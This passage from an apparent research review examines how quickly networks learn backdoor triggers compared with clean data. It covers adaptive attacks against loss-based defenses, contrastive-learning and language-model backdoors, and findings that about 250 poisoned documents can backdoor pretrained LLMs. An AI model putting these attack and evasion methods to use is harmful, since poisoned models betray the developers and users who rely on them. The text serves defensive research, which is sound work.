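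The all-to-X paper suggests that an attacker could choose X so that the network learns poisoned pictures at the same speed as clean ones. This might defeat a defense that compares average losses, but not necessarily one that compares whole loss trajectories. Nobody seems to have tested that second kind of defense against these attacks.

### Triggers optimized against a defense

Researchers who propose a defense often test it against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defense works. The results below come from such tests of three defenses that rely on how soon networks learn poisoned examples. All the tests used CIFAR-10, and the attacker could alter the training data but could not interfere after the victim's training began.

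| Defense | Aim of the attacker | Attack success without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Make the loss fall equally fast on poisoned and clean pictures | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| ASD | Make poisoned pictures resemble the target class internally | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Decoy shortcut | Slow the learning of poisoned pictures | 99.99% | 0% |
| Decoy shortcut | Keep the shortcut from learning the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% |
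| Decoy shortcut | Make poisoned pictures resemble clean ones internally | 80.84% | 1.90% |
| HARVEY | Distract the defense with copies of an easy clean picture | Not reported | At most 2.57% |

None of these tests rules out that an attacker could hide a trigger by slowing its learning, and most don't establish that the trigger was learned slowly.

#### Adaptive splitting

In its last stage, ASD treats as clean the pictures whose loss falls least when a copy of the network trains on them for one epoch. Gao and colleagues therefore had their attacker use a trained clean network to compute a trigger that makes the gradients of poisoned pictures small on that network, because a small gradient should mean a small fall in loss. The trigger could cover the whole picture and change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is a fairly generous limit.

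The attack's formula also rewards large gradients on clean pictures, but this part has no effect on the trigger because the trigger doesn't appear in those pictures.

A picture usually has a small gradient because the network already gives its label a probability near 1. The attacker's best trigger is therefore a pattern that already makes the clean network predict the target class. Under ASD, the loss on such a picture would fall only slightly because it is already low. This trigger disguises the poisoned picture as one the network has already learned, instead of making it slow to learn.

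The disguise has to work on the defender's network, which the attacker never sees. Gao and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to this. Their defense keeps changing which labels it uses, so its network passes through states quite unlike the clean network for which the attacker computed the trigger. Only the disguise failed to carry over to new networks. The backdoor itself still worked on them, with a success rate of 99.8% when no defense was used.

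They also varied the strength of the trigger and tested two other defenses. The entries are attack success rates.

| Largest change per pixel | Anti-backdoor learning | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Anti-backdoor learning appears to break down once the optimized trigger is moderately strong, but the defense's settings may have contributed more to these failures than the trigger did. In the same paper, the defense also failed against plain BadNets on CIFAR-10. BadNets succeeded 100% of the time at each of the loss thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and the defense worked only at a threshold of zero, which is ordinary training. The description of the adaptive test doesn't give the threshold. In two of the three failures in that test, clean accuracy was 72% and 75%, close to the 65% to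 73% in the failed BadNets runs.

In their other test, Gao and colleagues computed a trigger that moves poisoned pictures close to the target class in a trained network's internal representation. This trigger, too, planted a working backdoor in an undefended network but failed against ASD. The attackers in both tests worked from a trained model and never ran ASD to see which pictures it would treat as clean. They were therefore weaker than the attacker in Guo and colleagues' test of prototype-guided learning, who ran the defense repeatedly.

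#### The decoy shortcut

Zhu and colleagues tested slower learning of the trigger most directly. Their defense attaches a small shortcut to the network to learn the backdoor early in training, and removes the shortcut afterward. If the trigger took longer to learn, the shortcut might not learn it in time, and the main network could learn it instead.

Their attacker trains a stand-in network on the poisoned data and adjusts a separate trigger for each poisoned picture as training proceeds. The network tries to fit the labels, while each trigger is adjusted to keep the network's predictions on its picture as uncertain as possible. The triggers are faint, with a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel. In formula form, with $w$ for the weights and $\delta_i$ for the trigger on picture $i$, the attack is

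$$\min_{w}\left[\sum_{\text{all pictures}} \ell \;+\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} \max_{\delta_i}\, e\big(x_i + \delta_i\big)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $e$ is the entropy of the prediction.

The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defense and never with it. But the 99.99% seems to describe the stand-in network, whose training the attacker controlled. That network's clean accuracy was only 88.2% after ten epochs, compared with 94.5% for the defended network. Zhu and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the triggers losing much of their effect when a new network trains from random starting weights. If so, the attack might also have failed on an undefended network, and the defense would have had little to remove. Training a new network on the finished poisoned set without the shortcut would test this, but they don't report doing so. They also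 don't show the loss on the optimized pictures in a new network, so it's unclear whether learning was any slower there.

The attack on the shortcut itself has the same weakness, because the attacker's advantage did not carry over from the stand-in network to the defended one. In the stand-in network, the attacker held the shortcut's attack success rate down to 55.6% while the main network's reached 99.84%. But when Zhu and colleagues trained the defended network, its shortcut again learned the poisoned pictures first.

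The third attack, which made poisoned pictures resemble clean ones internally, was the weakest of the three before the defense. It used the small WideResNet-16-1 network and lowered the stand-in's clean accuracy to 75.6%. Zhu and colleagues report that after the defense, it left more of the backdoor in the main network than the other two attacks did, though its success rate was still only 1.90%.

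#### Copies of an easy picture

An attacker can mislead a defense that looks for low loss by making some clean pictures easier to learn, without changing the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this against HARVEY, which trains a network to learn the backdoor and little else. Their attacker replaces part of the clean data with many copies of a single airplane picture. A network learns the repeated picture quickly, so its loss falls early, as it does for the poisoned pictures. The researchers combined these copies with six ordinary attacks and ran each combination twice, once with "airplane" as the target class and once with "automobile".

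The highest attack success rate was 2.57%, for WaNet with "airplane" as the target. But the copies made HARVEY less precise and lowered clean accuracy, which ranged from 88.1% to 92.3%. Some of the accuracy was lost because the copies replaced real training pictures, not because of HARVEY.

HARVEY is well suited to withstand this attack because it flags every picture whose loss is below a fixed threshold, so adding copies doesn't push the poisoned pictures out of the flagged set. Anti-backdoor learning isolates only 500 pictures on CIFAR-10. If more than 500 copies had a lower loss than the poisoned pictures, it would isolate and unlearn only copies of an airplane picture. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't test the copies against anti-backdoor learning. This version of the attack is also easy to counter, because a defender could find exact duplicates with a simple search before training.

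### The choice of pictures to poison

Attackers usually add the trigger to randomly chosen pictures. Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three other strategies and found that the selection matters, especially at low poisoning rates. They also note that attack success varies a lot when researchers repeat an attack with a new random selection. Studies that report a single run at a low rate may therefore overstate or understate an attack's success by chance.

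Choosing better pictures to poison could make the network learn the trigger either later or sooner. It may let the attacker succeed with fewer poisoned pictures, and the network generally learns the trigger later when there are fewer of them. But pictures that make an attack more effective may also make the network rely on the trigger sooner. Hard-to-recognize pictures could do this in a clean-label attack, as the adversarial noise of Turner and colleagues does. Determining which effect is larger would require loss curves for different selections at the same poisoning rate, not just attack success rates.

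The Adaptive-Blend attack uses a faint trigger in training, but it also uses cover samples, so its results don't show how much the faint trigger alone delays learning.

### Whether an effective trigger must be easy to learn

According to Li and colleagues, a trigger has to be easy to learn, or the attack will be less effective or need much more poison. "Easy to learn" can mean that the network needs few examples or few epochs. Their argument mainly concerns the number of examples, but the loss gap depends on how many epochs the network needs to learn the trigger and how many it needs to learn the clean pictures.

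A network can learn a task slowly and still reach high accuracy. A ResNet-18, for example, needs many epochs to learn the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but it eventually classifies more than 90% of test pictures correctly. An attack with ten targets makes the backdoor about as hard to learn as this task, so the poisoned loss falls about as slowly as the clean loss, or more slowly. After training, the attack can still succeed nearly as often as the network classifies clean pictures correctly.

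The all-to-X results do support Li and colleagues' claim that making the trigger harder to learn weakens the attack. With only 100 poisoned pictures, going from one target to ten halves the attack's success. Adding poison restores much of that success, but it usually also makes the network learn the trigger sooner, so the attacker could lose the advantage of a slowly learned trigger. This did not happen with ten targets at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the loss on poisoned examples was still above the loss on clean ones in the early epochs.

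Narcissus doesn't fit even the argument that a trigger that is harder to learn needs more poisoned pictures. It succeeded with only 25 in the experiment where their loss stayed high throughout training, though the attacker has to compute the trigger pattern in advance. But because the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, their loss is an imperfect measure of how soon the network learns the trigger.

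The improved class assignments could test whether the two meanings of "easy" go together, because they let a network learn the same kind of backdoor from fewer examples. If the network also learns it in fewer epochs, the loss gap should widen as the attack gets stronger. The all-to-X paper plots no loss curves for these assignments. At a poisoning rate of 0.6%, anti-backdoor learning removed less of the improved attack than of the original, leaving attack success rates of 61.7% and 44.1%, respectively, with ten targets. The stronger attack was therefore at least no easier to remove, though part of that difference existed before the defense.

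## Contrastive learning and language models

Most of the loss curves described so far come from image classifiers trained from scratch on labeled pictures. Both the labels and the training from scratch may matter, because a trigger helps such a network early by predicting the label when the network knows nothing about the ordinary classes. Contrastive learning removes the labels, and language models usually start with much of the knowledge that the clean task requires.

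### Learning without labels

In contrastive learning, the software makes two altered views of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colors. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, its representation. Training pulls the two views of one picture together and pushes views of different pictures apart. SimCLR, the method DBD uses in its first stage, minimizes

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s(x,\,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,\,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{s(x,\,x^-)/\tau}}$$

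where $s$ is the similarity of two representations (between −1 and 1), $x^+$ is the other view of the same picture, the $x^-$ are views of other pictures, and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the matching view out of the batch. MoCo uses the same formula with a larger stored collection of other pictures, while BYOL only pulls matching views together. Afterward, a developer trains a small classifier on the representations with labeled pictures.

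An attacker can't plant false labels here, so the usual attack adds the trigger only to pictures of the target class. If every picture with the trigger shows a bird, the network may learn to represent the trigger as a feature of birds. It then represents a picture of a truck with the trigger close to pictures of birds, and the classifier labels it "bird".

### Supervised and contrastive attacks compared

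*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) records training losses under supervised and contrastive learning. The team, which is not the one that developed anti-backdoor learning, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained a ResNet-18 either with labels or with the contrastive methods SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo.

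The supervised runs used three triggers: a 5×5 patch in a random position, a change to certain frequencies of the picture, and a pattern computed by a generator for each picture. For the first two, the researchers poisoned only pictures of the target class, so the supervised and contrastive attacks altered the same kind of pictures. The generated pattern worked poorly when limited to that class, so they added it to pictures from all classes and changed the labels. The main contrastive runs used the frequency trigger.

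In the supervised runs, the poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss for every trigger, and for two of them it dropped to about zero within a few epochs. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-100, where the clean task is harder. In the contrastive runs, the poisoned loss fell at nearly the same pace as the clean loss for all three datasets and methods, though it was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset. SimCLR gave similar curves on CIFAR-10 with three other networks, and the patch trigger also produced no clear gap.

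The contrastive attacks worked, with success rates of 62% to 98% on CIFAR-10, compared with 32% to 99% for the supervised attacks. The researchers trained the supervised models for 20 epochs and the contrastive models for 500 to give them similar clean accuracy.

The contrastive loss formula also makes any gap look smaller on a plot. A SimCLR batch of 512 pictures has 1,024 views, so each view is compared with its one match and 1,022 other views. If the network represents all views identically, the loss is ln 1,023, or 6.9. At τ = 0.5, the value in this study, a network that gives matching views a similarity of 1 and all others a similarity of 0 still has a loss of about 4.9. The poisoned loss therefore can't fall to zero as it does in supervised training, however quickly the network learns the trigger.

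Ranking pictures by loss avoids this scale problem. Li, Pang and colleagues applied the isolation stage of anti-backdoor learning to both kinds of training on CIFAR-10, adjusting the loss threshold to fit the range of the contrastive loss. The table gives recall.

| Share of the training set isolated | Frequency, supervised | Frequency, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
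| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

At an isolation rate of 1%, the contrastive ranking was hardly better than chance, but at 5% it caught 39.6% of the poisoned pictures. The researchers attribute the higher recall at larger isolation rates mainly to the low poisoning rate, yet a random 5% of the training set would contain only 5% of the poison. Many poisoned pictures apparently had a fairly low loss without being among the lowest 1%. The pictures isolated at the 5% rate are still of little use for unlearning, because about 92% of them were clean.

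### Why the contrastive gap is small

In supervised training, the trigger alone can predict the label, so the network can ignore the rest of a poisoned picture. Li, Pang and colleagues argue that this shortcut doesn't work without labels. If the target class is birds, the trigger connects the poisoned pictures to one another, but only the birds in them connect them to the target class. The network therefore has to learn the trigger and the birds together, and the loss on poisoned pictures falls about as fast as the loss on clean ones.

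They tested this by strengthening the trigger. In supervised training, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there, while the representation of a poisoned picture kept less and less information about the original picture. In contrastive training, attack success rose and then collapsed. With SimCLR, the attack succeeded 57.0% of the time with a patch of size 5 but only 0.1% with a patch of size 10. With BYOL and MoCo, success peaked at size 10 and was below 1% at size 20. A very strong trigger seems to mask the birds, so the network no longer places the poisoned pictures near the target class.

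This is good evidence that a contrastive backdoor needs both the trigger and the content, but it comes from fully trained networks and doesn't show when they learned each. The clean task may also be easier early in training. The network can match two views of a clean picture using any distinctive texture or shape, without learning what birds have in common. The trigger would then give poisoned pictures less of a head start.

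The gap returned when the researchers used labels to fine-tune a SimCLR network that already had a backdoor. They trained it on 50 clean pictures per class and 50 poisoned pictures in total, and the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss. They conclude that fine-tuning behaves like other supervised learning. But the network had already learned to represent the trigger, and about 9% of the new training set carried it, so the test doesn't show how soon a clean pretrained network would learn a new trigger.

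The contrastive attack is also a problem for DBD, which first trains without labels to keep the network from connecting the trigger with a class. If the trigger appears only in pictures of birds, contrastive training can connect it with birds anyway. Li, Pang and colleagues found that the resulting classifier was about as confident on poisoned pictures as on clean pictures of the target class, so DBD's later split would not separate the two.

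The poison did stand out in another way, because the representations of triggered pictures formed a much denser cluster than those of any clean class. The clustering algorithm OPTICS found 99.6% of the poisoned pictures and flagged no clean ones, but it took an hour and a half. Another algorithm took about ten seconds and found 96.6%, but also flagged 10.2% of the clean pictures.

### The order in fine-tuned language models

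Developers usually fine-tune a language model that was pretrained on ordinary text, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. An attacker can poison these examples by inserting a rare word such as "bb" into some film reviews and labeling them all "positive".

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. During training, accuracy on clean test sentences rose before the attack success rate did. During that first rise, the model represented negative sentences with the trigger almost exactly like other negative sentences, so it had learned the task but not the backdoor.

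They called this early period the moderate-fitting stage and tried to keep the model in it by training for fewer epochs. The table shows their results for two other attacks on SST-2, one that inserts a fixed sentence and one that rewrites the review in the style of the Bible.

| Epochs | Clean accuracy, sentence | Attack success, sentence | Clean accuracy, style | Attack success, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
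| 1 | 90.8% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 86.2% |

After one epoch, the model had learned nearly all it would learn about reviews but only part of each backdoor. The lag was short, as the inserted sentence already worked 87.0% of the time after two epochs. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, training for fewer epochs hardly weakened an attack that changes sentence structure. The researchers suspect that the attack changes those articles so much that the model learns the trigger quickly.

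Restricting how training could change the model worked better. The researchers trained only small added modules and limited how freely their weights could vary. In one setup, tightening this limit lowered the success rate of the inserted-word attack from 97.2% to 8.1% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 93.7%.

To check whether this learning order was specific to triggers, they mixed 6,920 review sentences from SST-2 with 464 news articles and trained one model on both tasks. After one epoch, the model was within 1.3 percentage points of its ten-epoch accuracy on reviews but nine points short on news. So it learned the rarer task later, even without an attack.

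These experiments track test performance, not the training loss on poisoned and clean examples, and the two measures can give different learning orders. Suppose a model early in training classifies 85% of clean reviews correctly but follows the trigger only 10% of the time. Later it classifies 94% correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 because some reviews are ambiguous, and follows the trigger every time, with a loss of 0.01. The model finished learning the trigger first, even though it started learning the clean task earlier.

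This could explain a conflicting result in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024). That study trained BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, on poisoned SST-2 data and split what the model learned into low-frequency parts, which change gradually as the input changes, and high-frequency parts, which change abruptly. The backdoor was almost entirely low-frequency and converged much faster than the clean task, which gradually acquired more high-frequency detail. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which a language model's backdoor loss converged faster than its clean-task loss.

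A test of anti-backdoor learning on text fits the idea that the order changes during training. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) isolated the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after 1, 5 or 10 epochs. With a loss threshold of 0.5, the poisoned share of the isolated examples was 2.1%, 11.7% and 13.5%, respectively. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in most of the paper's tests, the isolated set contained less than half as much poison as a random sample of the same size after one epoch and more than twice as much after ten. Even after ten epochs, most of the isolated examples were clean, and the full defense left attack success rates between 67% and 91%.

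They also tried thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 and never got a precision above 15.6%. Those thresholds don't suit their datasets, which all have two classes. A model that guesses at even odds has a loss of 0.69, so training with a threshold of 1.0 would push it to do worse than guessing. The low precision may therefore be partly due to settings designed for ten classes.

### How pretraining could reverse the order

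Tang, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of a pretrained model already represent the meaning of a sentence, which makes the original task easier to learn than the backdoor. The linear example with $K$ clean features supports this, because a smaller $K$ means the trigger must be stronger for the network to learn it first. An untrained network must learn many separate features to classify pictures, so $K$ is large. A pretrained language model may already represent most positive reviews in a similar way, whatever words they use, which makes $K$ small. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger must be more than 0.6 times as strong as the content if $K = 100$, but more than six times as strong if $K = 1$. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

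If this is the reason, pretrained image networks should show the same reversal. Zhu, Qin and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. With a patch trigger and a low learning rate, clean accuracy was high in the first few epochs while attack success was still low. They note that the original curves for anti-backdoor learning came from networks with neither pretraining nor a low learning rate, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two changed the order. When the trigger was blended into the whole picture, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped the attack, so pretraining doesn't protect against every trigger, even for a short time.

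### Small models that absorb the trigger

The lower layers of a language model mostly represent words and phrases, and meaning emerges higher up. Tang, Yuan and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer in turn, with 5% of SST-2 poisoned. On the lower layers, the classifier fitted the poisoned examples within 300 to 500 updates, while the clean loss stayed high. So the usual order for images, poisoned before clean, reappears when the classifier's input represents only the words. In the contrastive image networks, however, attack success rose along with clean accuracy, from 15.2% with an early layer's output to 86.4% with the last layer's.

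Their defense attaches such a classifier, called a honeypot, to the first layer of the model. It trains with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{honeypot}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the label and $q$ is 0.5. The gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times $p^q$. Compared with ordinary training, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps only 32%, so the honeypot concentrates on what it already finds easy.

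The main model trains on an example only if

$$\frac{\text{honeypot loss on the example}}{\text{recent average loss of the main model}} > 0.1$$

Suppose the main model's recent average loss is 0.6. A poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.03, so the main model doesn't train on it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.65 has a ratio of 1.08 and stays in the training data. After training, the defender removes the honeypot.

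On SST-2, this cut attack success from 100% to 6.6% for an inserted word, 7.7% for an inserted sentence, 20.9% for Bible style and 22.9% for altered sentence structure. Clean accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Triggers that change the whole sentence were harder to remove, perhaps because the first layer represents them less clearly than a strange word.

The honeypot needs to train alone first. On SST-2, the inserted-word attack still succeeded every time when the honeypot had trained alone for 200 updates, but only 8.6% of the time after 400. At 32 sentences per update and 5% poison, 400 updates include about 640 exposures to the trigger. Adaptive attacks used less poison, correctly labeled cover samples, or only part of the trigger in each training sentence. A combination of all three succeeded 24.9% of the time.

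*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) also trains a deliberately weak "trigger-only" model, but combines its predictions with those of the main model instead of dropping examples. It uses a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the trigger-only model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is 0.99, so the main model gets a gradient of size 0.01 instead of 0.5 and learns little from that example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues later used their decoy shortcut in a similar role for images.

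The success of these defenses shows that a suitably restricted model can learn a trigger before it learns much about the task, but not that an unrestricted language model does so.

### The number of poisoned documents

Pretraining starts from random weights, as in most of the image experiments, but the poison is usually far rarer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (trainable weights). They scaled the amount of training text with model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

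The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

The study also recorded when the backdoor appeared. The researchers spread the poisoned documents evenly at random, so models with the same number of poisoned documents had each processed about half of them by the halfway point. Backdoors became effective at similar points in training for all model sizes, especially with 500 poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents processed therefore mattered much more than the amount of clean text between them. The largest model processed much more clean text than the smallest before learning the backdoor.

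Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger that switches its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, which would make the number of updates a better measure of learning speed than the number of examples. In fine-tuning tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to attack success.

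None of these experiments compares the loss on poisoned and clean text. In the gibberish attack, low loss could not reveal the poison, because the attacker draws each token at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can't predict the next token, so its loss on the gibberish would be about ln 200,000, or 12.2 per token, far higher than on ordinary text. This limit would not apply to a backdoor that makes a model produce a predictable answer.

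### Clean data that enables a backdoor

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user named "Michael". The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered "Michael" in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English.

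The extra training can't explain this, because a model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many updates as the model trained on the full mixture, still never answered in German. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the backdoor disappeared.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which takes a smaller change in its weights. Clean lists rule that out, leaving the name. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

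$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ are constants that keep the model close to its starting point. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives 0.76, while unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leave it at 0.03.

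Clean data can't replace poison entirely. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with 500 poisoned lists but not with 400. The result also doesn't necessarily contradict that of Souly and colleagues, whose models always trained on plenty of ordinary text without the trigger. Even in their fine-tuning tests on harmful requests, the model learned to refuse a counterpart of every poisoned request that lacked the trigger.

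The formula describes a finished model and does not include training time. The experiments measure how often models show the planted behavior, not the loss on poisoned and clean examples, so they don't show which the models learn first. Repeating the same poisoned examples worked nearly as well as adding new ones. Models trained once on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists showed the planted behavior at a rate of 84.0%, while models trained ten times on a tenth as many lists showed it at rates of 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs.

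A test on handwritten digits is closer to the image experiments. The researchers started with a small network that could already classify digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labeled "7", along with ordinary digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then labeled 9.8% of patched test digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. When the fine-tuning data also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, that rose to 60.5%. In both cases, the network labeled patched test digits from 0 to 4 as 7s almost every time. Without clean digits from 0 to 4, it could fit the poison by learning that those shapes mean "7", so a low loss on poisoned examples doesn't prove that a network has learned to follow the trigger on other pictures.
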